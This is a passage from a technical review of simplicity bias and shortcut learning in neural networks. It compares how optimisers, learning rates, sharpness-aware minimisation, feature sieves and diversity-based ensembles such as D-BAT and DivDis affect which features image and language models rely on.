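| 95% | SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| 95% | Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |
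| 99% | SGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| 99% | Adam | 0.2% | 0.4% | 71.4% |

With 5% exceptions, Adam made the networks rely somewhat less on the digits. With 1%, it made the photographs easier to decode but hardly changed the networks' predictions. A larger network, ResNet-34, showed the same pattern.

The comparison may exaggerate Adam's advantage because SGD did unusually badly here. Chew and Wang's network, also a ResNet-18 trained with 5% exceptions, relied more on the photograph than on the digit. Vasudeva and colleagues started SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.05 in Shah and colleagues' domino experiments. A low learning rate may itself increase reliance on shortcuts.

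The scale of the starting weights can also affect how Adam and SGD compare when the simple feature has exceptions, though it made no difference on LMS-7. On a version of Qiu and colleagues' staircase task in which the simple feature agreed with the core feature 90% of the time, Adam reached a test accuracy of 97.9% and SGD 89.6%. With starting weights a tenth as large, Adam reached 97.8% and SGD 96.1%.

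With pretrained networks, Adam improved worst-group accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and 0.6 on CelebA, which is less than the variation between runs. The gains on two language tasks were much larger. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.7% to 69.6%. Average accuracy also rose by almost 11 points, so part of the gain may come from Adam training language models better overall.

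### Why Adam can help here but not on the slabs

Adam's advantage depends on how features are spread across the input coordinates, because Adam rescales each weight separately. In Shah and colleagues' randomly rotated data, every coordinate mixed all the features. In Vasudeva and colleagues' clustered data, each feature had its own coordinate, and in their images, the patch and the digit occupied different pixels.

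A two-feature example shows the effect of rotation. Suppose the gradient is 1 for the weight on a linear feature and 0.004 for the weight on a slab. If each feature has its own input, Adam's first step moves both weights by η. After a 45-degree rotation, each input mixes the two features, and the gradients for the two inputs become about 0.704 and 0.710. Adam again moves both weights by η, but the network's response to the slab now depends on the difference between the two weights. The step leaves that difference unchanged, so the response to the slab does not change either.

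The rotation is probably not the only reason. The clusters overlap slightly, so using x₂ improves accuracy, whereas the linear coordinate in LMS-7 already classifies every point correctly, so the slabs can't improve it. The patch also predicted the label perfectly, but distinguishing a 0 from a 1 or 2 is far easier to learn than a 7-slab. Training with Adam on unrotated slab data would show how much the rotation matters.

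### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that has become popular for its speed. It works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Any update to the matrix is a sum of independent components, each with a strength (its singular value). Muon makes these strengths approximately equal before applying the update.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* works out the consequences for a linear network with two layers of weights. Ordinary gradient descent learns a component of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s, so a component of strength 4 takes a quarter as long as one of strength 1. With an idealised form of Muon, the learned part of each component after time t is

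min(t², s)

Both components then grow at the same rate until time 1, when the weaker one is complete. The stronger one is complete at time 2. So when two features predict the same label, the stronger one is no longer learned faster.

Researchers trained a small convolutional network on the ten MNIST digits, using either SGD or Muon. Each training image had an extra pixel lit in a position specific to its digit, so the pixel and the digit's shape both predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the network on images in which the pixel and the shape indicated different labels. With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied more on the shape, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

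SGD did better than Muon on digits without the pixel when the pixel used in training was faint, but worse when it was bright. The researchers attribute this to SGD favouring the stronger feature. A faint pixel is weaker than the digit, so SGD mostly learns the digit, while Muon learns both. A bright pixel is stronger than the digit, so SGD favours the pixel, and Muon is more likely to learn the digit.

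This comparison used each network's highest accuracy at any point in training. In practice, finding that point requires test images that lack the shortcut. The researchers report that SGD could beat Adam in this task, the opposite of the result with the coloured patch. Whether Adam resists shortcuts better than SGD therefore also depends on how strong the shortcut is.

Muon would still equalise its updates across components if the inputs were rotated, because the components would rotate with the data. Muon would therefore be better than Adam for testing equal updates on Shah and colleagues' rotated slabs.

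Losing the bias towards learning one thing at a time can also make networks generalize worse. In another experiment, small transformers learned to continue sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. They were then tested on steps of −2, which were not in the training data. The network trained with SGD handled steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

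### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on shortcuts. They attribute this partly to the networks' confident mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails.

The logistic loss shows how such mistakes could help. Suppose that a shortcut is right for 90% of the examples, and a network that uses only this shortcut gives every example a score of the same size. The exceptions' share of the total gradient weight then depends on how confident the network is:

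| Size of the score | Weight of an example that fits | Weight of an exception | Exceptions' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 94% |

At a score of 2.2, the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, and the two groups' effects on the shortcut cancel out. If large steps carry the network past this point, the exceptions dominate the gradient and push the network away from the shortcut and towards features that classify them correctly.

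Barsbey and colleagues tested a range of learning rates on several kinds of data, including coloured digits with 2.5% exceptions, dominoes with ten labels and 10% exceptions, and the natural images of CelebA and Waterbirds. Higher learning rates generally improved accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helped, and the networks' internal activations responded more to the core feature. The main graphs rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

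The proposed mechanism depends on examples where the simple feature predicts the wrong label, so it gives no reason to expect a higher learning rate to help on the original dominoes, where the digit is always right. Even when such examples exist, a higher rate does not always help. Shah and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3 on the noisy linear data, and none raised test accuracy above about 95%.

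The type of exception may explain this. The noisy examples all lie near the linear threshold, where the network's score is probably close to zero, so a network that uses the linear coordinate would seldom be confidently wrong about them. But a clear 0 above a truck can produce a very confident mistake.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Researchers designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find weights around which the loss changes little, in the hope that such solutions carry over better to new data. Each step has three parts:

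1. Move all the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
2. Calculate the gradient at this worse point.
3. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient there.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that sharpness-aware minimization suppresses features the network has already learned well, by evening out the influence of different examples and reducing the effective learning rate of those features.

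An invented example with two hidden units shows how. For a typical training example, the easy unit has an activation of 2 and an output weight of 2, and the hard unit has an activation of 0.2 and an output weight of 1. The signed score is 2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Suppose that SAM moves only the output weights, by a distance of 1. The easy unit contributes most to the score, so its weight falls most:

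| | Original weights | Worse point |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight, easy unit | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Output weight, hard unit | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Signed score | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Gradient weight of the example | 0.015 | 0.101 |
| Gradient passed to the easy unit | 0.030 | 0.101 |
| Gradient passed to the hard unit | 0.015 | 0.091 |

The network is less certain about the example at the higher-loss point, so the example regains influence. The hard unit also receives almost as much of the gradient as the easy one, instead of half as much. SAM therefore counteracts both the easy unit's head start and the loss of gradient that follows.

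To test the method, Springer and colleagues measured how often a linear classifier failed to decode each feature from the last layer. They called a feature hard if it was the more difficult of the two to decode after training with SGD.

| Dataset | Hard feature | Decoding error, SGD | Decoding error, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes with photographs | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Dominoes with clothing | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |
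| CelebA | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |

The improvement from SAM is clearest on CelebA and on the dominoes with photographs. On the other two datasets, it is no larger than about one standard deviation between runs. The easy feature also became easier to decode on three of the four datasets, so SAM did not simply replace the easy feature with the hard one there.

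These figures measure how well a feature can be decoded from the network's representations. The network's reliance on the feature may not have changed, as with Adam when there were 1% exceptions. On Waterbirds, the hard feature is the background, so representing it better would not by itself help a network recognise birds.

### Erasing simple features from the early layers

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) intervene more directly in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*. They assume that a network computes simple features in its early layers and that these features crowd out complex ones in later layers. To build the sieve, they attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two kinds of training.

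Most of the time, the main network trains as usual while the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate activations. The auxiliary network's gradients do not reach the main network, so it can use only features already present in those activations. At regular intervals, the researchers freeze the auxiliary network and change the main network's early layers until the auxiliary network can no longer tell the classes apart. With two classes, the target is a prediction of 50% for each. Later layers then have to predict the label from other information.

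The depth and position of the auxiliary network determine how complex the erased features can be. In domino images, the network might learn to recognise the digits but not the photographs, so the early layers would mainly lose information about the digits.

On dominoes in which both halves always predicted the label, the sieve made the digit harder to decode and the photograph easier to decode in later layers. Unlike SAM, the sieve also suppresses the simple feature. Removing a simple feature from the early layers can therefore help later layers represent a complex one, even when the simple feature predicts every training label.

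Tiwari and Shenoy also used pretrained ResNet-18 networks on natural images. They report relative improvements over other methods of 3.2% on BAR (photographs of human activities), 4% on ImageNet-9 (everyday objects grouped into nine classes) and about 11% on ImageNet-A (photographs that had misled earlier classifiers). Because these figures are relative, an 11% improvement on an accuracy of 30% would add about three percentage points.

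The sieve does not need labels for the spurious feature, but someone still has to choose where to attach the auxiliary network and how strongly to erase. The researchers choose these settings by accuracy on validation data. If the simple feature is as reliable there as in the training data, a network that uses it already scores well, so erasing it would do little to improve validation accuracy. The sieve could also remove a simple feature that is the right one to use.

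### The evidence by training choice

In the table, "weaker" means that the network relied less on the simple or spurious feature.

| Exceptions in training | Choice | Setting | Effect on the bias | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adam or RMSProp instead of SGD; activation function | Rotated slab data | None | Strong for small networks |
| None | Dropout, weight decay, scale of starting weights | Rotated slab data | None | Strong for small networks and mild dropout |
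| None | Starting from a slab-trained network | Rotated slab data | Weaker | Moderate: a direct test, but on one kind of data |
| None | Adam instead of SGD | Digits with a coloured patch | Weaker | Moderate: a large difference, but SGD did not show the extreme bias |
| None | Muon instead of SGD | Digits with an extra pixel | Stronger if the pixel is faint, weaker if it is bright | Moderate: one simple task, judged at each network's best moment |
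| None | SAM | Dominoes | Photograph easier to decode | Weak for reliance |
| None | Feature sieve | Dominoes | Photograph easier to decode, digit harder | Moderate for decodability, weaker for reliance |
| 1% | Adam instead of SGD | Dominoes | Almost none on predictions; photograph easier to decode | Fairly strong: two architectures, five runs each |
| 5% | Adam instead of SGD | Dominoes | Weaker | Moderate: SGD had a low learning rate |
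| About 5% | Learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3 | Noisy linear data | None | Strong for this dataset |
| 2.5% to 10% | Larger learning rate | Coloured digits, dominoes with ten labels | Weaker | Fairly strong for the direction, unclear for the size |

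## Does the effect appear outside constructed datasets?

In most experiments so far, researchers built the competing features into the data. To find complete neglect in natural data, they would have to identify a feature that the network could have used, show that it predicts the label, and randomise it without changing anything else. The last step is especially hard in photographs because their features overlap.

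The same problem arises with text. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. It edits the sentences, then uses the language model Qwen3-32B to check that the original label is still right. Qwen3-32B judged labels correctly for only 80.3% of 1,350 human-annotated sentence pairs. So if a classifier changes its answer after an edit, the right answer may have changed too.

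Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests, most of which do not require a list of features.

### A proof about unused directions

Morwani and colleagues test directions of the input instead of named features. They call a network biased if a few directions determine its outputs even though the remaining directions also predict the label well.

They prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer develop this bias on data that meet these conditions:

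- Within each class, the coordinates are independent of one another.
- On the first coordinate, positive examples start at γ and extend upwards, and negative examples start at −γ and extend downwards, where γ is at least 1.
- On every other coordinate, the positive class includes the values −1 and +1 and the negative class includes 0, so no single threshold separates them.
- At least one of these other coordinates still separates the classes perfectly.

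An earlier theorem shows that if training such a network from small starting weights converges, it reaches the largest possible margin in weight space. Morwani and colleagues prove that only one function has this margin:

f(x) = [ReLU(1 + γx₁) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²))

The other coordinates do not appear in the formula, so randomising them would not change any score, however many complex coordinates there are.

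A small calculation shows why adding complex coordinates doesn't help. In this theory, the squared weights of each hidden unit add up to 1, and the network's score is the average of the units' outputs. With γ = 1, the formula gives every example a signed score of at least 0.35. A network that used only complex coordinates with the values −1, 0 and +1 could not guarantee a signed score above 0.125, even with a million of them. A unit that spreads its limited weight over many coordinates receives a mixture of −1s and +1s, which partly cancel. In the input space, by contrast, each additional coordinate would make the network harder to attack.

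This theorem describes the end of training, whereas Shah and colleagues' theorem describes the start. Unlike theirs, it applies only when the gap between the classes is wider on the linear coordinate than on any other. Since γ is at least 1, the gap is at least 2 on the linear coordinate and at most 1 on the others. The proof therefore doesn't show that a network would rely on a simple feature with a narrow gap rather than a complex one with a wide gap.

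Morwani and colleagues also proved a result for networks with larger starting weights, which barely move during training. It covers a narrower set of data, with γ at least 7, and applies only to the predicted labels, so the scores might still depend on the other coordinates.

### Measurements on photographs

The researchers froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small network with one hidden layer (a head) on its 2,048 output features. They found the directions that a head used most by taking the strongest components of its first layer of weights. These directions are therefore weighted sums of pretrained features rather than of pixels.

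They then combined two images by taking the values along these directions from one image and the rest from the other. The table shows how often the predicted label changed when they replaced each part. The last column gives the accuracy of a new head trained without the first head's directions. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Directions | Label changes, other directions replaced | Label changes, these directions replaced | Accuracy of first head | Accuracy of second head |
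|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two-class version | 1 | 6.4% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 12.0% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 36.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Domino images | 1 | 5.4% | 45.2% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

On Waterbirds, three of the 2,048 directions largely determined the label, yet a head that could not use them was almost as accurate. Replacing the other directions still changed the scores by an average of 16% to 39% across the five datasets, so the heads fail Shah and colleagues' strictest test, which requires the scores to stay essentially the same.

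A more basic difficulty is that a direction can combine several features. Suppose every swan has a colour of +0.9 and a shape of +0.5, and every bear has −0.9 and −0.5. A network that scores animals by colour plus shape depends on only one direction. The unused direction, colour minus shape, is +0.4 for swans and −0.4 for bears, so a second network could classify every animal with it. The first network would therefore look biased by this test, even though it uses both features.

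The single direction in two-class Imagenette is weak evidence for the same reason. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, even if it uses all 2,048 features. The 150 directions for ImageNet are more informative because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

Pretraining also limits what the experiment can show. The frozen ResNet-50 had already learned to recognise everyday objects, and the experiments on retraining the last layer showed that its features alone supply most of what a classifier needs for Waterbirds. The measurements therefore show which available features a new head uses, not whether a deep network trained from random weights would learn them. They also do not show whether the three Waterbirds directions represent the bird, the background or both. The head concentrates strongly on a few directions, but the experiment does not show that it completely ignores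 any recognisable feature.

When the heads started from larger weights, their weight matrices did not become concentrated in this way, so the researchers instead searched for a few directions that preserved the correct predictions while the rest gave uninformative ones. They found such directions on all five datasets, but the fit varied. Replacing everything outside these directions changed 0.5% of the labels on the domino images and 20.7% on Waterbirds.

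### Combining the two heads

The second head also suggests a way to build a more robust classifier. Morwani and colleagues call the method OrthoP:

1. Train a head and find the directions it uses.
2. Remove those directions from the features of every example.
3. Train a second head on what remains.
4. Average the scores of the two heads, with suitable weights.

To check whether the two heads differed, the researchers calculated the share of the more accurate head's errors that the other head avoided. On Waterbirds, this share was 2.9% for two heads trained independently and 14.5% for two trained with OrthoP. On two-class Imagenette, it rose from 3.9% to 21.2%. The heads trained with OrthoP were more diverse, but they still shared most of those errors. Some images may be hard for both heads, or the second head may have recovered much of the same information from other directions.

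When the researchers added random noise to the pretrained features, the combined heads kept more of their accuracy than two independently trained heads, and generally did about as well as a pair trained with Teney and colleagues' method. This test is weak evidence of how the heads would cope with new backgrounds or adversarial attacks, because random noise in the features resembles neither.

### Harder groups in balanced data

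A preference for easy patterns could also do harm when no shortcut is available. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2023) divided datasets into groups of equal size, with no association between group and label. To compare two groups, they trained a separate network on each and one network on both, then measured the gap in test accuracy between the groups under each setup.

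Suppose separate networks reach 95% accuracy on an easy group and 85% on a hard one, a gap of 10 percentage points. If a shared network reaches 96% and 80%, the gap grows to 16 points. Bell and Sagun call this growth difficulty amplification, and the amplification factor here is 16/10, or 1.6.

In a controlled test, a single ResNet-18 learned two tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The easy task was to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard task was to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The network learned the easy task's training images much faster. It eventually labelled every training image correctly, but its test accuracy on the hard task stayed lower than that of a network trained on the hard task alone.

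In two natural datasets, they also found larger gaps between groups than separate training predicted. The gap in FairFace was between racial groups when networks estimated age from faces, and the gap in Dollar Street was between household income levels when networks recognised objects. The size of the effect depended on the architecture, the number of weights and the length of training.

This is a preference among examples, not among features of the same example. A network cannot ignore the hard group without making training errors, so the result fits simplicity bias but does not show the extreme form. The CIFAR-100 result may also have another cause. In the combined task, aquatic mammals share a label with one of the hard classes, and the network must tell them apart from the other, which neither separate task requires.

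Bell and Sagun also found that the difficulty of separating two classes is hard to predict from the data alone. The distance between the classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in how well a ResNet-18 separated them, and other models ranked the pairs differently. This also makes it harder to identify the "simplest" feature of a natural dataset in advance.

### Coarse patterns in images of texture

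The closest natural parallel to the noisy linear coordinate comes from *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. The researchers studied images in which fine texture matters more than an object's outline, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into wave patterns of different frequencies, from gradual brightness changes across the whole picture to fine detail. They could then remove any band of frequencies without deciding what it represented.

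Researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights and removed one frequency component at a time from the test images. Accuracy depended mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. The lowest component accounted for 28% of accuracy in classifying ground types and 24% in classifying tissue samples.

The researchers then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, and on tissue samples it went from 84% to 88%. It should have fallen if these frequencies had been the most useful part of the images. The finer patterns could therefore support better predictions than the original networks made, even on test data from the same source.

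Relying on low frequencies also made networks fragile. Simulated fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Networks trained without the lowest frequencies did up to 40% better in fog. CIFAR-10 classifiers relied on a wider range of frequencies, and removing the lowest ones raised their accuracy by only 0.6%.

These results show a harmful preference for low frequencies in natural images, but the networks did not ignore higher frequencies completely, since those still contributed to accuracy. Removing a component only from the test images produces unfamiliar pictures, as blanking out half of a domino does, so part of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliarity. Some of the gain from retraining may also come from removing irrelevant differences in lighting. And, as the earlier comparison of definitions showed, a low-frequency pattern does not necessarily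 require a simple decision rule.

Pretraining reduced the problem in some models. The researchers trained linear classifiers on frozen features to recognise types of ground. With DINOv2, an image model, removing the lowest frequencies still improved accuracy, but by at most 1.5%. With DINOv3, a larger successor, accuracy stayed about the same. With CLIP, it fell sharply because the model's features depended heavily on low frequencies and could not make up for their loss.

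### What pretrained language models find easy to extract

Language models are a different test, because pretraining can make a seemingly complex feature easy to use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) begins with a puzzle about BERT, an early language model. After training on a standard inference task, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet a decoder could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

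They suspected that BERT neglected this information because word overlap was easier to extract. To test the idea, they measured how many bits it took to describe each feature's labels using the pretrained model, much as Marty and colleagues later measured the complexity of rules. They then calculated

relative extractability = bits for the spurious feature / bits for the core feature

A value above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract.

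The researchers created 20 training sets of English sentences for models to judge as grammatical or not. In one, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was sentence length. They varied the share of exceptions (ungrammatical sentences with the spurious feature) from none to half, and recorded how many exceptions a model needed before it classified the test sentences almost perfectly.

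The easier the core feature was to extract, the fewer exceptions the models needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. When the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models' decisions did not appear to depend on the spurious feature at all, even without exceptions. When the core feature was much harder to extract, some models kept using the spurious feature until exceptions were common.

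Pretrained models can therefore rely almost entirely on one feature, which may be the one that people consider more complex. But the sentences came from simple artificial grammars rather than natural text. The researchers also did not change how extractable a feature was, so the correlation does not prove that models use a feature because it is extractable.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) gave RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, training data that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well. RoBERTa tended to follow the grammatical rule only after a large amount of pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' test to models trained with rewards and found the same kind of bias.

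### Shortcuts in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models with examples that two features explained equally well, as in the original domino images. The models' preference for shallow cues varied with the task and the model. They generally followed the sentiment of a sentence rather than its length or whether it contained a word such as "food". When comparing two sentences, the basic model tended to follow word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow meaning.

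Newer models still show some preference for simple features. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that language models tend to conclude that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words, even when it does not follow.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested text length, a cue unrelated to meaning. They gave Llama 3 8B and four other models 16 labelled examples, taking the shortest texts from one class and the longest from the other, so that length and meaning both predicted the label. A model that used length should do worse on long texts from the first class and short texts from the second.

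Accuracy fell on such texts. The effect generally appeared with about eight examples and grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce it. Size made no consistent difference among models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

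The falls in accuracy show that the models relied partly on length, but not that they ignored meaning. Schoch and Ji also trained models on data with a length bias, then reduced the models' bias with a prompt whose examples had the lengths reversed. This made the predictions more accurate, but the new examples may have cancelled one length cue with another without making the models rely more on meaning.

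## Can models be forced to learn different features?

The training methods described so far try to change which features a single network uses. Another approach is to train several networks on the same labelled data, push them towards different features, and choose between them later. The push is necessary because networks trained separately tend to rely on the same feature.

### Why ordinary ensembles fail

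An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, usually trained from different random starting weights. It helps when the networks make different mistakes. If three networks are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Shah and colleagues found that ensembles improved accuracy on synthetic data in which all the features were equally simple, probably because different starting weights led the networks to learn different features. But when the simplest feature was a noisy linear coordinate, the ensembles' accuracy stayed at 75%. Every network relied on that coordinate, so combining them did not correct their errors.

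Picking the best network in an ensemble helps little if the networks are all alike. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained pairs of networks on a version of Waterbirds from which they had removed every image with a mismatched background. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble and 36.0% when they used a few extra labels to pick the better network.

### Penalising similar gradients

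A diversity penalty is a training term that punishes several models for using the same features or making the same predictions. Teney and colleagues base theirs on input gradients. A classifier's input gradient lists how much its top score would change if each input number rose slightly, so it indicates which inputs the classifier responds to. They train many classifiers at once and minimise

loss = Σᵢ (classification loss of gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ) · ∇gⱼ(xₖ)

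where gᵢ and gⱼ are two of the classifiers, xₖ is a training example, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results.

In the example of swans and bears, a score that equals colour has the gradient (1, 0), and one that equals shape has the gradient (0, 1). The gradients of two copies of the colour classifier have a dot product of 1, while those of the colour and shape classifiers have a dot product of 0. The penalty therefore favours a pair that uses both features.

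The classification loss makes all the classifiers agree on the training examples. Because their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as an input moves away from those examples. Teney and colleagues did not penalise similar weights, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, reordering the hidden units changes the weight matrices but not the output.

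They tested the method on the four-part collages described earlier. The table shows the best network in each collection when only one part remains predictive. The first two rows repeat the earlier results for comparison.

| Training | MNIST digit | SVHN house number | Fashion-MNIST clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this part predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
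| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| 32 networks with spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 8 networks with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

With 96 networks, the collection included good classifiers for the house numbers and clothing, and one that made some use of the photographs. The training data contained no exceptions, and the researchers did not tell the networks where the parts were, so the improvement came from the penalty.

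Penalties that act on each network separately did not work. Besides spectral decoupling, Teney and colleagues also tried two penalties on the size of the input gradients, and the best networks scored between 49.8% and 50.7% on everything except the digits. Dropout at its best setting did only a few percentage points better. These methods can change how strongly a network responds to the digit, but if every network has the same penalty, nothing pushes one of them towards a different part of the input.

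Each penalised network still relied mainly on one part of the image. In a collection of 32, the best network for house numbers scored 79.3% on them but only about 51% on the digits and photographs. The method changed which parts a network ignored, but it did not produce a network that used all four.

### Different pixels, same feature

Two networks can have unrelated input gradients and still use the same feature. For example, one might recognise a digit from its upper half and the other from its lower half. Both rely on the digit, but their gradients involve different pixels, so the dot product is zero.

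Teney and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the networks one after another. Each new network used another pixel of the same digit, never a different part of the collage. Training all the networks together worked much better, although their best networks still fell short of the accuracy in the table's first row.

With larger images, networks have more ways to satisfy the penalty without using a new feature. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method and trained 16 networks on the original collages, which are 16 by 16 pixels. The best scores were 86.3% on house numbers, 65.9% on clothing and 60.8% on photographs. When they doubled the images' width and height, all three scores fell to between 49% and 52%.

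Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) had similar trouble in *Agree to Disagree* with dominoes made of two digits. With two classifiers, they could improve accuracy only slightly on images with an uninformative top half unless they gave up accuracy on ordinary images. They note that Teney and colleagues used up to 96 classifiers, so a larger collection might have done better.

### Why disagreement isolates the second feature

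One can also compare the networks' predictions, rather than their gradients, on images where the features conflict. These images do not need labels. Suppose all the training images show white swans or dark bears, and a first network has learned to use only colour. We also have unlabelled photographs of white bears and black swans.

If colour and shape each have two possible values, there are only four rules that fit the training data. They differ in what they predict for the two new kinds of animal:

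| Rule | White bear | Black swan | Answers that differ from the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use colour | Swan | Bear | 0 of 2 |
| Use shape | Bear | Swan | 2 of 2 |
| Swan only if white and swan-shaped | Bear | Bear | 1 of 2 |
| Swan if white or swan-shaped | Swan | Swan | 1 of 2 |

A second network that fits the training data and disagrees with the first on every unlabelled image must use shape, because the labelled images rule out reversing the colour rule and the unlabelled images rule out using colour again. It doesn't need the correct label for a white bear to do this.

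Pagliardini and colleagues turned this argument into a method called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). They train the first network as usual, then train a second with the loss

loss = classification loss on labelled images + α × agreement on unlabelled images

For two classes, the agreement on an image is

−log [ p₁(swan) × p₂(bear) + p₁(bear) × p₂(swan) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would give different answers if each picked its answer at random with these probabilities. Suppose that the first network is 99% sure a white bear is a swan. If the second is equally sure of this, the agreement is 3.92. If the second is 99% sure it is a bear, the agreement falls to 0.02.

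Their theorem covers the same case as the table, in which two binary features always match in training and never match in the unlabelled set. If the first network relies on one feature alone, the best second network relies on the other alone. The second feature need not be complex, because the theorem also applies if the first network uses shape and the second uses colour.

### Making predictions independent

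Lee and colleagues developed a similar method, DivDis, at about the same time. It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. All the heads learn to fit the labelled images, but training also encourages their predictions on unlabelled images to be statistically independent.

They reject complete disagreement because a network that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on exactly the same feature. Their diversity penalty is instead the mutual information between two heads' predictions:

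mutual information = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b. The mutual information is zero if one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. It is 1 bit if each head predicts two labels equally often and the heads always agree or always disagree. Another term keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix, so a head cannot become independent by giving every image the same label.

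Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of white swans, white bears, black swans and dark bears. The colour and shape rules then agree on half the images, and their mutual information is 0. The other two rules in the table each share 0.31 bits with the colour rule. Minimising mutual information therefore also selects the shape rule, but from a different mixture of unlabelled images.

### Results on the dominoes

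Both research groups tested their methods on dominoes without labelled exceptions. The table shows accuracy on test images with random digits. For the two diversity methods, it gives the result of the better network or head.

| Method | Unlabelled photographs | Accuracy from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 50.0% |
| D-BAT | Cars and trucks | 73.3% |
| D-BAT | Other CIFAR-10 categories | 58.0% |
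| DivDis | Cars and trucks | Over 75% |

These are large improvements over chance. Lee and colleagues also tried two methods that give more weight to difficult examples or groups. Both stayed near 50%, because a model that relies on the digit makes no training errors for these methods to emphasise.

The networks still fell well short of the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached on photographs alone, probably in part because D-BAT used LeNet, a much smaller network. With clothing in place of photographs, D-BAT reached 94.8%, compared with 52.9% for standard training.

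In the third row, the unlabelled images contain frogs, cats and other categories absent from the labelled data. A second network could then use the digit for cars and trucks but give the opposite answer for other kinds of photograph. It would satisfy both parts of the loss without learning to tell a car from a truck. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that this kind of failure can happen when distinguishing unlabelled images from labelled ones is easier than learning a new feature. It may explain much of the drop in accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%. On the clothing dominoes, the same change lowered accuracy only to 89.0%.

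DivDis can also find more than two features. With four heads, it reached 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs in the original collages. Doubling the width and height of the images hardly changed these scores, whereas the gradient penalty failed at that size. But the comparison favours DivDis, because it also had unlabelled collages in which the four parts varied independently, while the gradient penalty needs only the labelled collages.

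### Natural images

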